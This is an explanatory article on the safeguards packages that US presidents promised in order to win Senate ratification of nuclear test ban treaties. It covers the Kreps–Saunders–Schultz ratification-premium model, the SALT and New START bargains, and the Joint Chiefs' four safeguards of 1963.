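# Domestic safeguards demanded as the price of ratifying nuclear test ban treaties

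## Nuclear test bans and the promises attached to them

A nuclear test ban treaty is an agreement between states not to set off nuclear explosions, or not to set them off in certain places or above a certain size. The United States Senate has voted on three main ones: the Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) of 1963, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) of 1974 and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996. Each treaty came with a list of promises about what the United States would do on its own, such as keep running its weapons laboratories and watch other countries' nuclear programmes more closely. American officials call these promises safeguards, and the list for each treaty its safeguards package. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, supported the 1963 treaty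 on condition that it came with such a package. In 1999 their chairman testified that they backed the comprehensive ban "with the safeguards package."

### What a nuclear test is for

States test nuclear weapons for several reasons, and what a state loses under a ban depends on what it still needs to learn. The most obvious reason is to find out whether a new design works. India's government said that its tests of May 1998 had supplied a database for designing weapons of different yields, for different uses and delivery systems. A test can also show what a nuclear explosion does to other equipment. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said in 1971 that without the underground tests since 1963, the United States would not have fairly reliable knowledge of vulnerability during a missile's launch and re-entry. A state may also test to check that a warhead already in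 its stockpile still works.

One series of tests can serve several of these purposes. Medalia (2005), in *Nuclear Weapons*, reports that the French armed services wanted France's last tests, in 1995 and 1996, to check existing warheads, validate a new one and help develop a computer system that would make further testing unnecessary. Medalia cites a Natural Resources Defense Council count of 1,030 tests by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union, 210 by France, and 45 each by Britain and China. After a thousand tests, much of the American worry about a total ban concerned the weapons already built. Opponents argued that only testing could ensure they would work as intended.

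A weapon's yield is the energy its explosion releases, usually measured in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. In March 1954 the United States set off a device at Bikini atoll that it expected to yield eight megatons, or eight million tons of TNT. It yielded about 15 megatons, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the inhabitants of an atoll. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, which reprints a State Department history, rising concern about fallout and the prospect of still larger explosions spurred efforts to halt testing.

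### What each treaty bans and leaves open

The LTBT bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions of any number and size, as long as no radioactive debris leaves the territory of the state that conducts them. The American, British and Soviet negotiators began in July 1963 by seeking a total ban, but they could not agree on how to monitor underground tests. They settled for the three environments where they were much more confident of detecting violations. The ban also covers peaceful explosions, because nobody could distinguish them from weapon tests without further controls. In 1988, six countries proposed extending the treaty to every environment. However, each of the three original parties can veto an amendment, and the United States made clear at a conference in January 1991 that it would do so.

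The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applies the same limit to peaceful explosions, so that neither country could pass off a large weapon test as civil engineering. Both could still test as often as they liked below the limit. The US Senate approved the TTBT only in 1990, after the United States had insisted on renegotiating both treaties to strengthen their verification provisions.

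The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, of any size, anywhere, so the argument is now about what counts as an explosion. The United States interprets the treaty as setting a zero-yield standard, which prohibits any experiment that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Subcritical experiments are legal under that standard because they use conventional explosives to put plutonium under great pressure without starting such a reaction. The United States carried out 21 of them in Nevada between 1997 and May 2004. Computer simulation is also legal. Both are part of stockpile stewardship, the American programme that maintains and assesses warheads without explosive tests. The treaty's supreme interests clause lets a party withdraw when extraordinary events endanger its highest interests.

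### Advice and consent

An American president can sign a treaty but cannot ratify it alone. The Constitution lets the president make treaties with the "Advice and Consent of the Senate", provided two thirds of the senators present agree. The fraction has a precedent in the Continental Congress, which had no executive. The U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent* relates that treaties then took effect only when nine of the thirteen states approved. Alexander Hamilton defended the new arrangement, arguing that the president and Senate together offered more security than either would alone.

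The president ratifies treaties once the Senate has consented, although people often say that the Senate ratifies them. Arthur Rynearson made this point in an interview for the Senate's oral history. He also concluded that since the Senate may refuse its consent for any reason, it may attach conditions to it, which is important for test bans.

The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the procedure. The Foreign Relations Committee can report a treaty to the full Senate or take no action, in which case the treaty remains pending, even into later Congresses. On the floor, senators can first amend the treaty's text. They then consider a resolution of ratification, the document by which the Senate consents, and can attach reservations, understandings and declarations to it. These changes need only a simple majority. The final vote on the resolution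 needs two thirds, as does a motion to postpone the treaty indefinitely, which would dispose of it permanently.

With all 100 senators present, a treaty needs 67 yes votes, so 34 senators can block it. A president whose party holds 55 seats and votes unanimously for the treaty still needs 12 votes from the other side. The senators who hold those last votes can demand the most in return, because they know the treaty fails without them. Opponents can also sink a treaty by winning a simple majority for a reservation that the other country would never accept.

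Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), give the party breakdown of the Senate's votes on arms control treaties since 1945. The shares for the three test bans, as percentages of the senators of each party who voted, are these:

| Treaty | Date of Senate vote | Yes–no | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 24 September 1963 | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
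| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 25 September 1990 | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 13 October 1999 | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |

In 1963 senators from both parties opposed the treaty, and eleven of the nineteen who voted no were Democrats, from President Kennedy's own party. The treaty still passed with fourteen votes to spare. By 1999 the vote split almost entirely along party lines. Swan (1999), in *Senate-Test Ban Vote*, reported for Voice of America that only four Republicans voted for the treaty, after days of quarrelling over its merits and the timing of the vote. The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) shows that one Democrat, Robert Byrd, answered only "present", so the yes and no votes add up to 99. The treaty fell nineteen votes short of the 67 it needed. It had a safeguards package, as the other two treaties did, so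 a package cannot by itself explain why a treaty passes.

### What counts as a safeguard

The Congressional Research Service defines safeguards as unilateral measures, consistent with a treaty, that the United States can take to strengthen its nuclear weapons and nuclear intelligence. More generally, any state can promise such measures to offset the risks it sees in a treaty. The safeguards promised in 1963 were continued underground testing, well-supported laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring. The LTBT allowed all of these measures, and the United States could take them without Soviet agreement.

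Unlike a safeguard, an amendment changes the text of the treaty, so the other parties have to accept it. Reservations are harder to separate from safeguards. In international law a reservation normally limits the obligations of the state that makes it, but senators have used the word more loosely, for conditions of many kinds. On 23 September 1963, the day before the final vote, Barry Goldwater of Arizona offered a reservation that made American ratification depend on a complete withdrawal of Soviet nuclear weapons and military personnel from Cuba, under United Nations inspection. It lost by 17 votes to 75, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 127*. John Tower of Texas wanted to delay the treaty until its original parties had revised it to provide adequate on-site inspections. Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129* records that his proposal lost by 16 to 76. Either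 condition would have made the treaty depend on Soviet action. Much of a safeguard's appeal is that a president can offer it to a hesitant senator without reopening the negotiations.

Tower wanted a verification measure, a means of checking that the other parties comply. The CTBT has a large one, a worldwide network of stations that monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Of the 337 facilities planned, 307 were certified and operating by July 2026. The network is part of the treaty and serves all its members. A promise by the United States to spend more on its own detectors and intelligence analysts is instead a safeguard, even though its purpose is much the same.

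The word "safeguards" causes confusion because the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, also uses it for its inspections and other checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. A test ban safeguard is a promise that a government makes to its own legislature and generals, and no foreign inspector checks whether the government keeps it.

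How firmly such a promise binds depends on its legal form, which has varied. Kennedy gave his assurances in a letter. In 1990 the Senate put the safeguards into its resolution of ratification as a declaration, and qualified them as "consistent with national interests and resources", which gave later governments considerable discretion. In 1999 senators agreed to make them conditions binding on the president. Senator Joseph Biden argued that conditions in the resolution would bind future presidents, whereas President Clinton's policy statements could not. The conditions never took effect because the Senate rejected the treaty.

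### Where the comprehensive ban stands

The CTBT has not entered into force, thirty years after it opened for signature. Support for it is nearly universal, with 188 signatories and 179 ratifications according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing Treaty universalisation* (2026), a statement by the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that runs the monitoring network. But the treaty takes effect only when all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The negotiators chose states with nuclear reactors, so the list includes every country whose tests would matter most.

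Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. Islands Business' *Tonga ratifies global nuclear test ban treaty in Pacific milestone* names the nine states as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023, and the other five have signed without ratifying. Nine were also missing in June 2009, but Indonesia has since ratified and Russia has taken its place on the list. The entry-into-force rule lets each of these states hold up the whole treaty, much as the two-thirds rule lets 34 senators hold up American ratification.

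The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2026) describes a largely informal worldwide halt to testing, which only North Korea has broken this century, most recently in September 2017. The halt has held so far, although Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

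### The steps from signature to judgement

A government that wants its legislature to accept a test ban has a series of jobs to do, roughly in this order:

1. Find out whose consent the treaty needs, and what those people want for it.
2. Write the safeguards package.
3. Draw the line between the tests that the treaty bans and the research that it permits.
4. Fund a substitute for the knowledge that tests used to supply.
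5. Take the treaty to a vote.
6. Keep the promises, year after year, under presidents and legislators who did not make them.
7. Judge the price: whether the concessions at home left enough of the restraint that they were supposed to buy.

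## Whose consent is needed and what it costs

A government can find the people able to block its treaty by ranking the senators from most to least willing to support it. With all 100 present, the 67th, whom political scientists call the pivotal legislator, decides the outcome. White House staff try to work out this ranking, though they can't do it exactly. Kreps and colleagues quote a November 1978 memo by Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for President Carter's National Security Council. She wrote that the administration had to keep the votes it had and win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators to pass a coming missile treaty.

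Undecided senators rarely have time to study missiles and verification, so they follow a colleague who has studied them. Lawton Chiles of Florida told a reporter that the missile treaty "hurts your head" and that most senators looked for somebody they could trust. In 1979 that was often Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat with conservative credentials. Senator Ernest Hollings told the chamber that nobody in Congress was better informed about defence (Congressional Record, 1979). Nunn was a potential endorser, a legislator with a reputation for expertise whose support reassures colleagues that a treaty is safe.

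The least an endorser will accept is the smallest concession that makes the treaty look better to them than no treaty. Their public demands can exceed this minimum. In September 1979, Defense Secretary Brown and Budget Director McIntyre told Carter in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown* that Nunn had proposed as much as 5 percent annual growth in defense spending after inflation, but that in private he seemed to have some flexibility on the numbers.

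### Why a dove pays more

Kreps and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why some presidents concede more than others to win consent. In the model, a president proposes a cut in military effort, an endorser decides whether to back it, and a pivotal legislator then votes. The president and the endorser know whether the rival country will keep its side of the treaty, but the legislator can only estimate the odds.

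All three weigh military strength against everything else the country could do with its resources. Each one's payoff is

(1 − m) + g · m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of its resources the country devotes to its military, and f is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for other uses. The fraction m / (m + f) is the country's part of the two states' combined military effort and represents its power over the rival. The number g is how much a person values that power, so hawks have a higher g than doves.

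A treaty lowers both m and f. If the rival cheats, f stays where it was and the country has simply weakened itself. A hawk would never sign on those terms, so a hawk's signature is evidence that the rival will comply. However, someone with a low enough g wants to cut m even without a treaty, and would sign knowing that the rival would cheat. The signature of such a president tells the pivotal legislator nothing about the rival. This is the logic behind the old saying that only Nixon could go to China. (It has a limit. The most hawkish presidents in the model sign nothing, because the least the rival will accept is more than they would give up.)

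In the model, a legislator who always approved a dovish president's treaties would invite bad ones, so the legislator must sometimes reject them, including some that are safe. The president can avoid this risk by proposing a cut modest enough that a hawkish endorser supports it without getting anything in return. The president can also keep the deeper cut and offer the endorser something else they value, known as a side payment. Kreps and colleagues call the resulting cost the ratification premium. It is usually military spending in areas the treaty does not cover, since an endorser who traded nuclear security for a local project such as a bridge would look corrupt and convince nobody.

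A hawk's endorsement can carry weight even when everyone knows the president won it with concessions. The hawk would suffer from an unsafe treaty, and so would demand much larger concessions to endorse one. Other senators can see what the president conceded, and if a well-informed hawk settles for modest concessions, the treaty is probably safe. This also explains why the president bargains with the endorser instead of going straight to the pivotal legislator. To convince an uninformed senator directly, the president would have to offer concessions so large that no president with a bad treaty would match them.

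### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Kreps and colleagues. Both states initially devote 0.30 of their resources to the military. Under the treaty, the rival reduces its share to 0.20, and the home country cuts its share by 0.20, to 0.10. Nobody gains if the president loses.

| | g | Payoff with no treaty | Payoff if the rival complies | Payoff if the rival cheats |
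|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.4 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Pivotal legislator | 1.2 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Endorser | 2.0 | 1.70 | 1.57 | 1.40 |

The president gains from the treaty even if the rival cheats, which is why the president's assurances are so unconvincing. If the rival complies, the legislator neither gains nor loses, since 0.90 + 1.2 × 0.10/0.30 = 1.30. This legislator will therefore accept a cut of at most 0.20. The endorser would lose from a cut that deep and would accept only about 0.15.

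To close that gap, the president can promise about 0.05 of new military effort outside the treaty, which brings the endorser back to 1.70. If the rival were going to cheat, the endorser would need the whole 0.20 back, so a legislator who sees the endorser accept 0.05 can infer that the rival will comply. The treaty nominally cuts the country's military effort by 0.20, but the effort falls by only 0.15. The president's payoff is still higher, at 1.02 instead of 0.90.

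In their appendix, Kreps and colleagues restrict g to values above four times the rival's effort, so that everyone wants to spend less when the rival does. With these numbers the limit is 1.2. The legislator's g equals that limit and the president's is below it, but the illustration depends only on the payoffs in the table.

### SALT I and SALT II

The evidence for the model comes from two pairs of agreements with Moscow, all of which dealt with long-range nuclear forces rather than nuclear tests. In each pair, a Republican president negotiated one agreement and a Democrat the other.

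President Nixon signed the two SALT I agreements (from Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) in May 1972. One restricted missile defences. The other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, at levels that gave the Soviet Union more launchers. According to Poole (2013), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972*, the chiefs asked on 2 June for three "assurances" in return for their support: intelligence good enough to check Soviet compliance, modernised weapons, and vigorous research and development. These were much like the safeguards of 1963. The chiefs also opposed a comprehensive test ban, because their new weapons needed testing.

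Van Cleave (1972) had advised the American delegation and disliked the result. In *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, he told senators that a yes vote should be "Yes, but…", by which he meant yes with safeguards and defence programmes. He reported that the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs would accept the agreements only with money for the B-1 bomber and a new missile submarine.

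Nixon could meet these demands easily. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later said that these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway", and Nixon had asked for extra submarine money before he concluded the agreements. Nixon also backed an amendment calling for equal numbers of weapons in any future treaty. It came from Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat whose endorsement had been important to the 1963 test ban. The Senate approved both agreements by 88 votes to 2. According to Poole, the first of the new submarines did not enter service until 1981, nor the first B-1 until 1986, and Congress never funded the missile defence of Washington that the chiefs had wanted.

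SALT II, which Carter signed in June 1979, set broader limits. Carter had cancelled the B-1 and spoken at his inauguration of eliminating nuclear weapons, so hawks did not take his word that the treaty was safe. Jackson was the obvious endorser. An official Defense Department history records that Nixon had already let him choose the chiefs' representative at the talks, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny. But Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, who led the Senate's Republicans and had presidential ambitions, also opposed it, which left Nunn as the remaining possible endorser.

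Nunn had some worries about the treaty text, but *Senator Nunn Sees U.S. Arms-Lag Peril*, a contemporary press report, judged that his vote would depend more on the military programmes Carter offered alongside it. In July 1979 Nunn asked for military spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter had promised 3 percent, as he had already pledged to the NATO allies, and Brown and McIntyre advised him not to go higher. On 18 September, Nunn told the Senate that even 5 percent would not be enough. Strom Thurmond wanted as much as 8 percent.

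Carter moved a long way towards them. In *United States Defense Policy Remarks to Members of the Business Council*, delivered on 12 December, Carter (1979) announced real growth of more than 5 percent in defence funding for 1981 and an average of more than 4½ percent over five years. He argued for SALT II in the same speech. He later said that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to extract promises of higher spending.

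It is hard to say how much of the increase was meant to win ratification, because Carter cited Iran, where militants had taken American hostages in November, and the Soviet build-up as reasons to spend more. The offer did not quite settle the matter. Nineteen senators, including Nunn, wrote to Carter about the country's slipping military position. In his reply of 17 December, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, Carter (1979) thanked them for commending the five-year defence programme. About ten days later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside.

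In the model's terms, the invasion persuaded senators that the rival could not be trusted, and they then wanted more concessions than the president could give. Kreps and colleagues cite the historian Dan Caldwell's judgement that the treaty would otherwise have passed in mid to late August. This is a guess, since the vote never took place, but White House papers show that a bargain was well advanced. The papers also show that the bargain risked losing support on the other side, as three senators had written to Carter in March to warn him against building up the arms that the treaty did not cover.

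### The Moscow Treaty and New START

President George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads. It relied on the inspections of an earlier treaty and had none of its own. Senator John Kerry, a Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered." But Democrats who favoured arms control preferred it to no treaty, so Bush won their support with almost no concessions. The Senate voted 50 to 45 against Kerry's proposal to strengthen verification, and approved the treaty by 95 to 0 in March 2003.

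New START, which President Obama signed in April 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads. It counted each bomber as one warhead no matter how many it carried, so by some counts Bush's Moscow Treaty had made deeper cuts. New START also had new inspections, which gave senators more to examine. Kreps and colleagues argue that, judging by its terms, it should have passed as smoothly as the Moscow Treaty.

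Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for New START, and the Republicans had more or less left the bargaining to Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had led the campaign against the CTBT in 1999. The administration contacted Kyl at least thirty times in fifteen months. When Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May, he promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear weapons complex, which he said was more than he would have chosen to spend. Republicans then made large gains in the November elections. A Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up", and Obama added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion over ten years.

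Kyl withdrew his support in November, and The Moscow Times (2010) reported shortly before the vote that he looked likely to oppose the treaty even though he had won the money. He compared Obama's negotiators to a customer who tells a car dealer, "I'm not leaving here until I buy a car." The comparison fairly summarizes the dove's problem, which is that if the other side knows a president badly wants a deal, the senators who have to judge it know too.

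Obama kept the offer of money open and found another endorser in Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican who was also to the right of the pivotal senator. Former Republican secretaries of state also supported the treaty. In the Congressional Record (2010), Senator Johnny Isakson thanks the Foreign Relations Committee's leaders for amendments to the resolution of ratification that secured missile defence and modernisation, the two contentious points. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 to 26 on 22 December. Congressional Digest's *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty* (2010) reports that 13 Republicans voted yes.

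The model assumes that neither the payment nor the treaty goes ahead without the other. Kyl's case suggests that real bargains are less binding. A president who meets a senator's demands cannot make him support the treaty, and the senator can keep asking for more until the vote. The modernisation money still helped win Republican votes, because senators who had trusted Kyl to decide how much to ask for could accept the amount without his support.

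### How much four cases can show

The pairs show that a Republican and a Democrat can bring broadly similar agreements to the Senate and have to make very different concessions, but not that party made the difference. In each pair, the Republican's agreement came first, while relations with Moscow were good. The Democrat's came after relations had worsened, with Soviet interventions abroad in the late 1970s and Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008. Senators therefore had reason to demand more in 1979 and 2010, whoever was president. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control perfectly for international conditions or for the terms of the agreements. They do cite Michael McFaul, who said that legislators would have taken Bush's word where they did not take Obama's, but he served on Obama's National Security Council and was hardly a neutral witness.

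Deciding what counts as a premium is also difficult. Nixon's submarine does not count because he wanted it anyway. The evidence for that is decent, but a hawk who makes a concession can always say that he wanted to. A fair test needs budget plans from before the bargaining started, and those exist for only some of these programmes. Nunn also fits the theory imperfectly. The model predicts that the endorser will be more hawkish than the pivotal senator, but a standard score based on voting records puts Nunn slightly to that senator's left in 1979. The score measures general ideology, though, and may miss his views on defence.

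The three test bans do not settle whether hawkish presidents win Senate approval more easily. Kennedy, a Democrat, won approval in 1963 with help from Jackson and the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, but Clinton, also a Democrat, failed in 1999. Nixon was a hawk, yet the Senate took sixteen years to approve the TTBT after he signed it.

### The chiefs, the laboratories and the rival

Kreps and colleagues deliberately leave the Joint Chiefs out of their equations. They regard the chiefs' support as necessary but not always sufficient, and they study the concessions a president makes beyond those the chiefs have already received. For a test ban, this omits a large part of the concessions, since the safeguards package was originally the chiefs' own condition. Presidents can reduce what the chiefs demand by appointing like-minded officers. By the model's logic, however, an officer whom a dovish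 president picked for agreeing with him should reassure senators less.

The weapons laboratories do not appear in the model either, although some of the money goes to them. Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote* describes the New START payment as modernisation funding for nuclear weapons complexes such as Los Alamos. Under a test ban, the laboratories advise on whether warheads will keep working without tests, and they receive the money that their advice calls for. In the model, the size of an endorser's demand is informative because endorsers demand more to support an unsafe treaty. But a laboratory might ask for a lot under any treaty simply because it wants the budget, and senators would then learn less from the size of the request.

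The rival in the model makes one fixed concession and never reacts. A real rival might refuse to cut its forces while the other side expands in areas the treaty does not restrict, though Kreps and colleagues found no sign that Moscow objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered. A real rival might also concede more. Joe Clare's *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* (2014) argues that adversaries have a reason to be generous to a dove with hawkish opponents at home, because failure could bring a tougher successor to power. The president could then win over hawkish senators partly with concessions from abroad. Kreps and colleagues doubt that this removes the premium, since an endorser can always demand more once the president has signed.

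### Hawks, doves and polarisation

Later research supports the idea that voters trust hawks who make peace. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found through survey experiments that hawks are better placed at home than doves to start a reconciliation with an enemy. But the experiments measured public opinion, and few voters follow arms control closely. In a Pew Research Center poll just before the New START vote, 83 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence of how a senator interprets a colleague's endorsement.

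*To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) limits the hawk's advantage to countries where voters can remove their leaders. An autocrat does not need to convince the public, and the insiders who can remove him often know as much about foreign affairs as he does, so they don't need to judge his motives by his reputation. Doves in such systems can act on their wish to cooperate, and foreign governments like dealing with them because they are eager to reach agreement. Goldfien's examples are Mikhail Gorbachev, who negotiated with Ronald Reagan, and Egypt's Anwar Sadat, who negotiated with Israel's Menachem Begin. Both cases pair an elected hawk with an autocratic dove, and both succeeded, so they illustrate the theory but are a weak test of it. If Goldfien is right, the ratification premium is mainly a feature of democracies, and an outsider could learn little from it about what it takes to win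 consent in Moscow or Beijing.

Within the United States, Kreps and colleagues expect polarisation to increase the safeguards demanded for ratification. It widens the gap in views between a Democratic president and the pivotal senator, and it gives the other party more to gain from denying the president a success. Outsiders cannot tell these motives apart, because a partisan senator votes just as a more hawkish one would. Suppose the endorser in the worked example values a defeat for the president at 0.10. The deepest cut this endorser will accept without new effort then falls from about 0.15 to 0.10, and the new effort needed to win support for a cut of 0.20 doubles from 0.05 to 0.10.

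This prediction comes from the algebra, and two Democratic presidents thirty-one years apart are too few to establish a trend. It fits New START, which met more opposition on the final vote than any earlier arms treaty with Moscow that the Senate had approved. The prediction also implies that some Democratic presidents will refuse to make the extra concessions and look for arrangements that need no two-thirds vote, such as executive agreements. Halting tests without a treaty, as the United States has done since 1992, also avoids those concessions, but it leaves a later president free to resume testing.

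## The Joint Chiefs' four safeguards and the 1963 vote

The 1963 safeguards came from officers who had not wanted a test ban. That April, the Joint Chiefs argued that the United States needed an energetic programme of tests "in all environments" to stay ahead in nuclear weapons technology. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, judge that the chiefs would have doomed a treaty by testifying against it. President Kennedy therefore needed their support before he could count on Senate approval.

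### How the chiefs came round

On 9 July 1963, six days before talks with Khrushchev opened in Moscow, Kennedy discussed the problem with Vice President Johnson, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, the chiefs' chairman. The John F. Kennedy Library (2007) has released a recording of the conversation. Taylor warned that several chiefs were criticising a test ban in private and might do the same before Congress. Kennedy said he did not mind who testified once he had presented his own case. But he feared that the chiefs would formally find against even an atmospheric ban and that their finding would leak while his negotiator, Averell Harriman, was in Moscow, in which case "we would be in a terrible shape".

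A week later the chiefs made just such a finding, though in a top secret paper. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), dated 16 July, they concluded that a ban on all but underground tests "would be militarily disadvantageous" and that only overriding nonmilitary considerations could justify it. They had set six criteria:

1. Giving up all but underground tests must not significantly weaken the United States relative to the Soviet Union.
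2. Secret Soviet tests must not do so either.
3. American underground testing must go on fast enough to ensure progress.
4. The United States must stay ready to test in the atmosphere.
5. It must accept reasonable evidence of a forbidden test as proof of a violation, and be willing to withdraw because of it.
6. Withdrawal must be simple and quick.

The chiefs doubted that the treaty would meet either of the criteria about relative strength. They estimated that the Soviets could occasionally set off explosions without being caught, either of up to 20 kilotons at 10 to 50 kilometres above remote parts of the southern hemisphere, or very large ones in outer space.

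Less than four weeks later the same officers supported the treaty. In the meantime they had asked for political advice. On 27 July, Taylor sent the Secretary of State seven questions (Taylor 1963, *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk*) and told him the answers would have an important bearing on what the chiefs said to the Senate. Taylor asked how far the treaty would widen the split between Moscow and Beijing, how it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and what would happen abroad if the United States now rejected it.

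The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave their verdict on 12 August in the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They now judged the treaty by four criteria. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant lead in any militarily important area that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. Successful cheating must not seriously upset the balance of military power. The United States must be able to withdraw without undue delay. If the treaty failed either of the first two criteria, it must bring adequate advantages elsewhere.

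The allowance for advantages elsewhere was new. The chiefs had also taken underground testing and atmospheric readiness off the list of criteria. They still considered both important, but as things the United States should do alongside the treaty, and they recommended them as safeguards. This change let the chiefs keep both demands and still support the treaty. They would have to oppose a treaty that failed a criterion, but a treaty could not fail a safeguard, which concerned what the United States did after ratifying.

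### What the chiefs expected to lose and gain

The chiefs believed that the Soviet Union led in high-yield weapons, in knowledge of the effects of very large explosions, and in getting more yield from a given weight. They rated the two countries about even at intermediate yields and the United States somewhat ahead at low ones, though they admitted that the Soviets might have run very small tests undetected. The Soviets also seemed further along in missile defence. But when the chiefs counted weapons and delivery systems as well as technology, they considered the United States clearly ahead in its ability to wage strategic nuclear war.

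If both sides obeyed the treaty, the chiefs expected the technological balance to shift somewhat against the United States. The United States could not catch up in high-yield weapons, but the Soviets could probably catch up in low-yield weapons eventually by testing underground. Both sides could build missile defences, though not as good as they could with further atmospheric tests.

By August the chiefs were much less worried about Soviet cheating. In July they had listed six fields in which the Soviets could pull ahead by using every chance to test in secret. In August they called the likely gains "a relatively minor factor" in the overall balance, as long as the United States maintained adequate safeguards. They cited no new evidence about what the Soviets could do, although by then they had consulted the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and others.

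The remaining disadvantage was the Soviet lead in very large weapons, which the chiefs said the United States could not overcome under the treaty. They pointed out that they had not considered weapons of that size important in the past. They also wrote that possible political gains offset the technological disadvantages they could foresee. If the treaty divided the Soviet Union and China further, that would be "a major political achievement" with military benefits. If most of the world signed, it would help restrain the spread of nuclear weapons and ease international tension. This part of their judgment was a diplomatic forecast, for which they had needed the State Department's help, so the chiefs did not give senators a purely military opinion.

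The Joint Chiefs' most serious reservation was their fear of "a euphoria in the West" that would erode vigilance and the willingness of the United States and its allies to keep paying for defence.

### The wording of the four safeguards

The chiefs said that certain safeguards could reduce the treaty's risks, and listed these:

1. Underground testing: "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programmes, designed to add to knowledge and improve weapons in every area that would matter to the country's military posture.
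2. Laboratories: modern facilities, and programmes in theoretical and exploratory nuclear technology that would attract scientists and keep them working on weapons.
3. Readiness: the facilities and resources to begin atmospheric tests promptly, if the United States considered them essential to its security or if the Soviet Union abrogated the treaty or any of its terms.
4. Monitoring: a better capability, "within feasible and practical limits", to check compliance, detect violations and keep track of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

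The chiefs demanded readiness to test because of recent experience. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 after long preparation. The United States began underground tests within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April. The chiefs worried that the Soviets might do the same under the treaty, breaking it abruptly and then conducting a full series of atmospheric tests. They were satisfied with the exit clause, which let either side leave on 90 days' notice, but leaving would help the United States less if it was not ready to test.

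Kennedy had already promised much of this. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) told senators on 8 August, four days before the chiefs reported, that the laboratories would stay active, underground testing would continue and the country would be ready to test in the atmosphere if necessary. He also mentioned additional means of detection. The chiefs put these policies in firmer language and made them conditions, which senators could now hold him to.

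### Testimony for and against

Taylor took the four safeguards to the Senate in mid-August and made clear that the chiefs' support depended on them. Some senators suspected that civilians had pressured the chiefs. Time magazine printed an exchange in which Richard Russell, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, asked Taylor whether superiors had applied pressure of "the arm-twisting kind". Taylor said they definitely had not.

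The administration had influenced the chiefs' choice through its timing. On 21 July McNamara proposed a paper on whether the ban was in the American interest. John McCone, the director of the CIA, objected that the government had already made its decision and that a reappraisal would leak. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), McCone's own note of the meeting, records that McNamara withdrew the proposal. By the time the chiefs reported, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had signed the treaty, so opposing it would have meant asking the United States to disown its signature.

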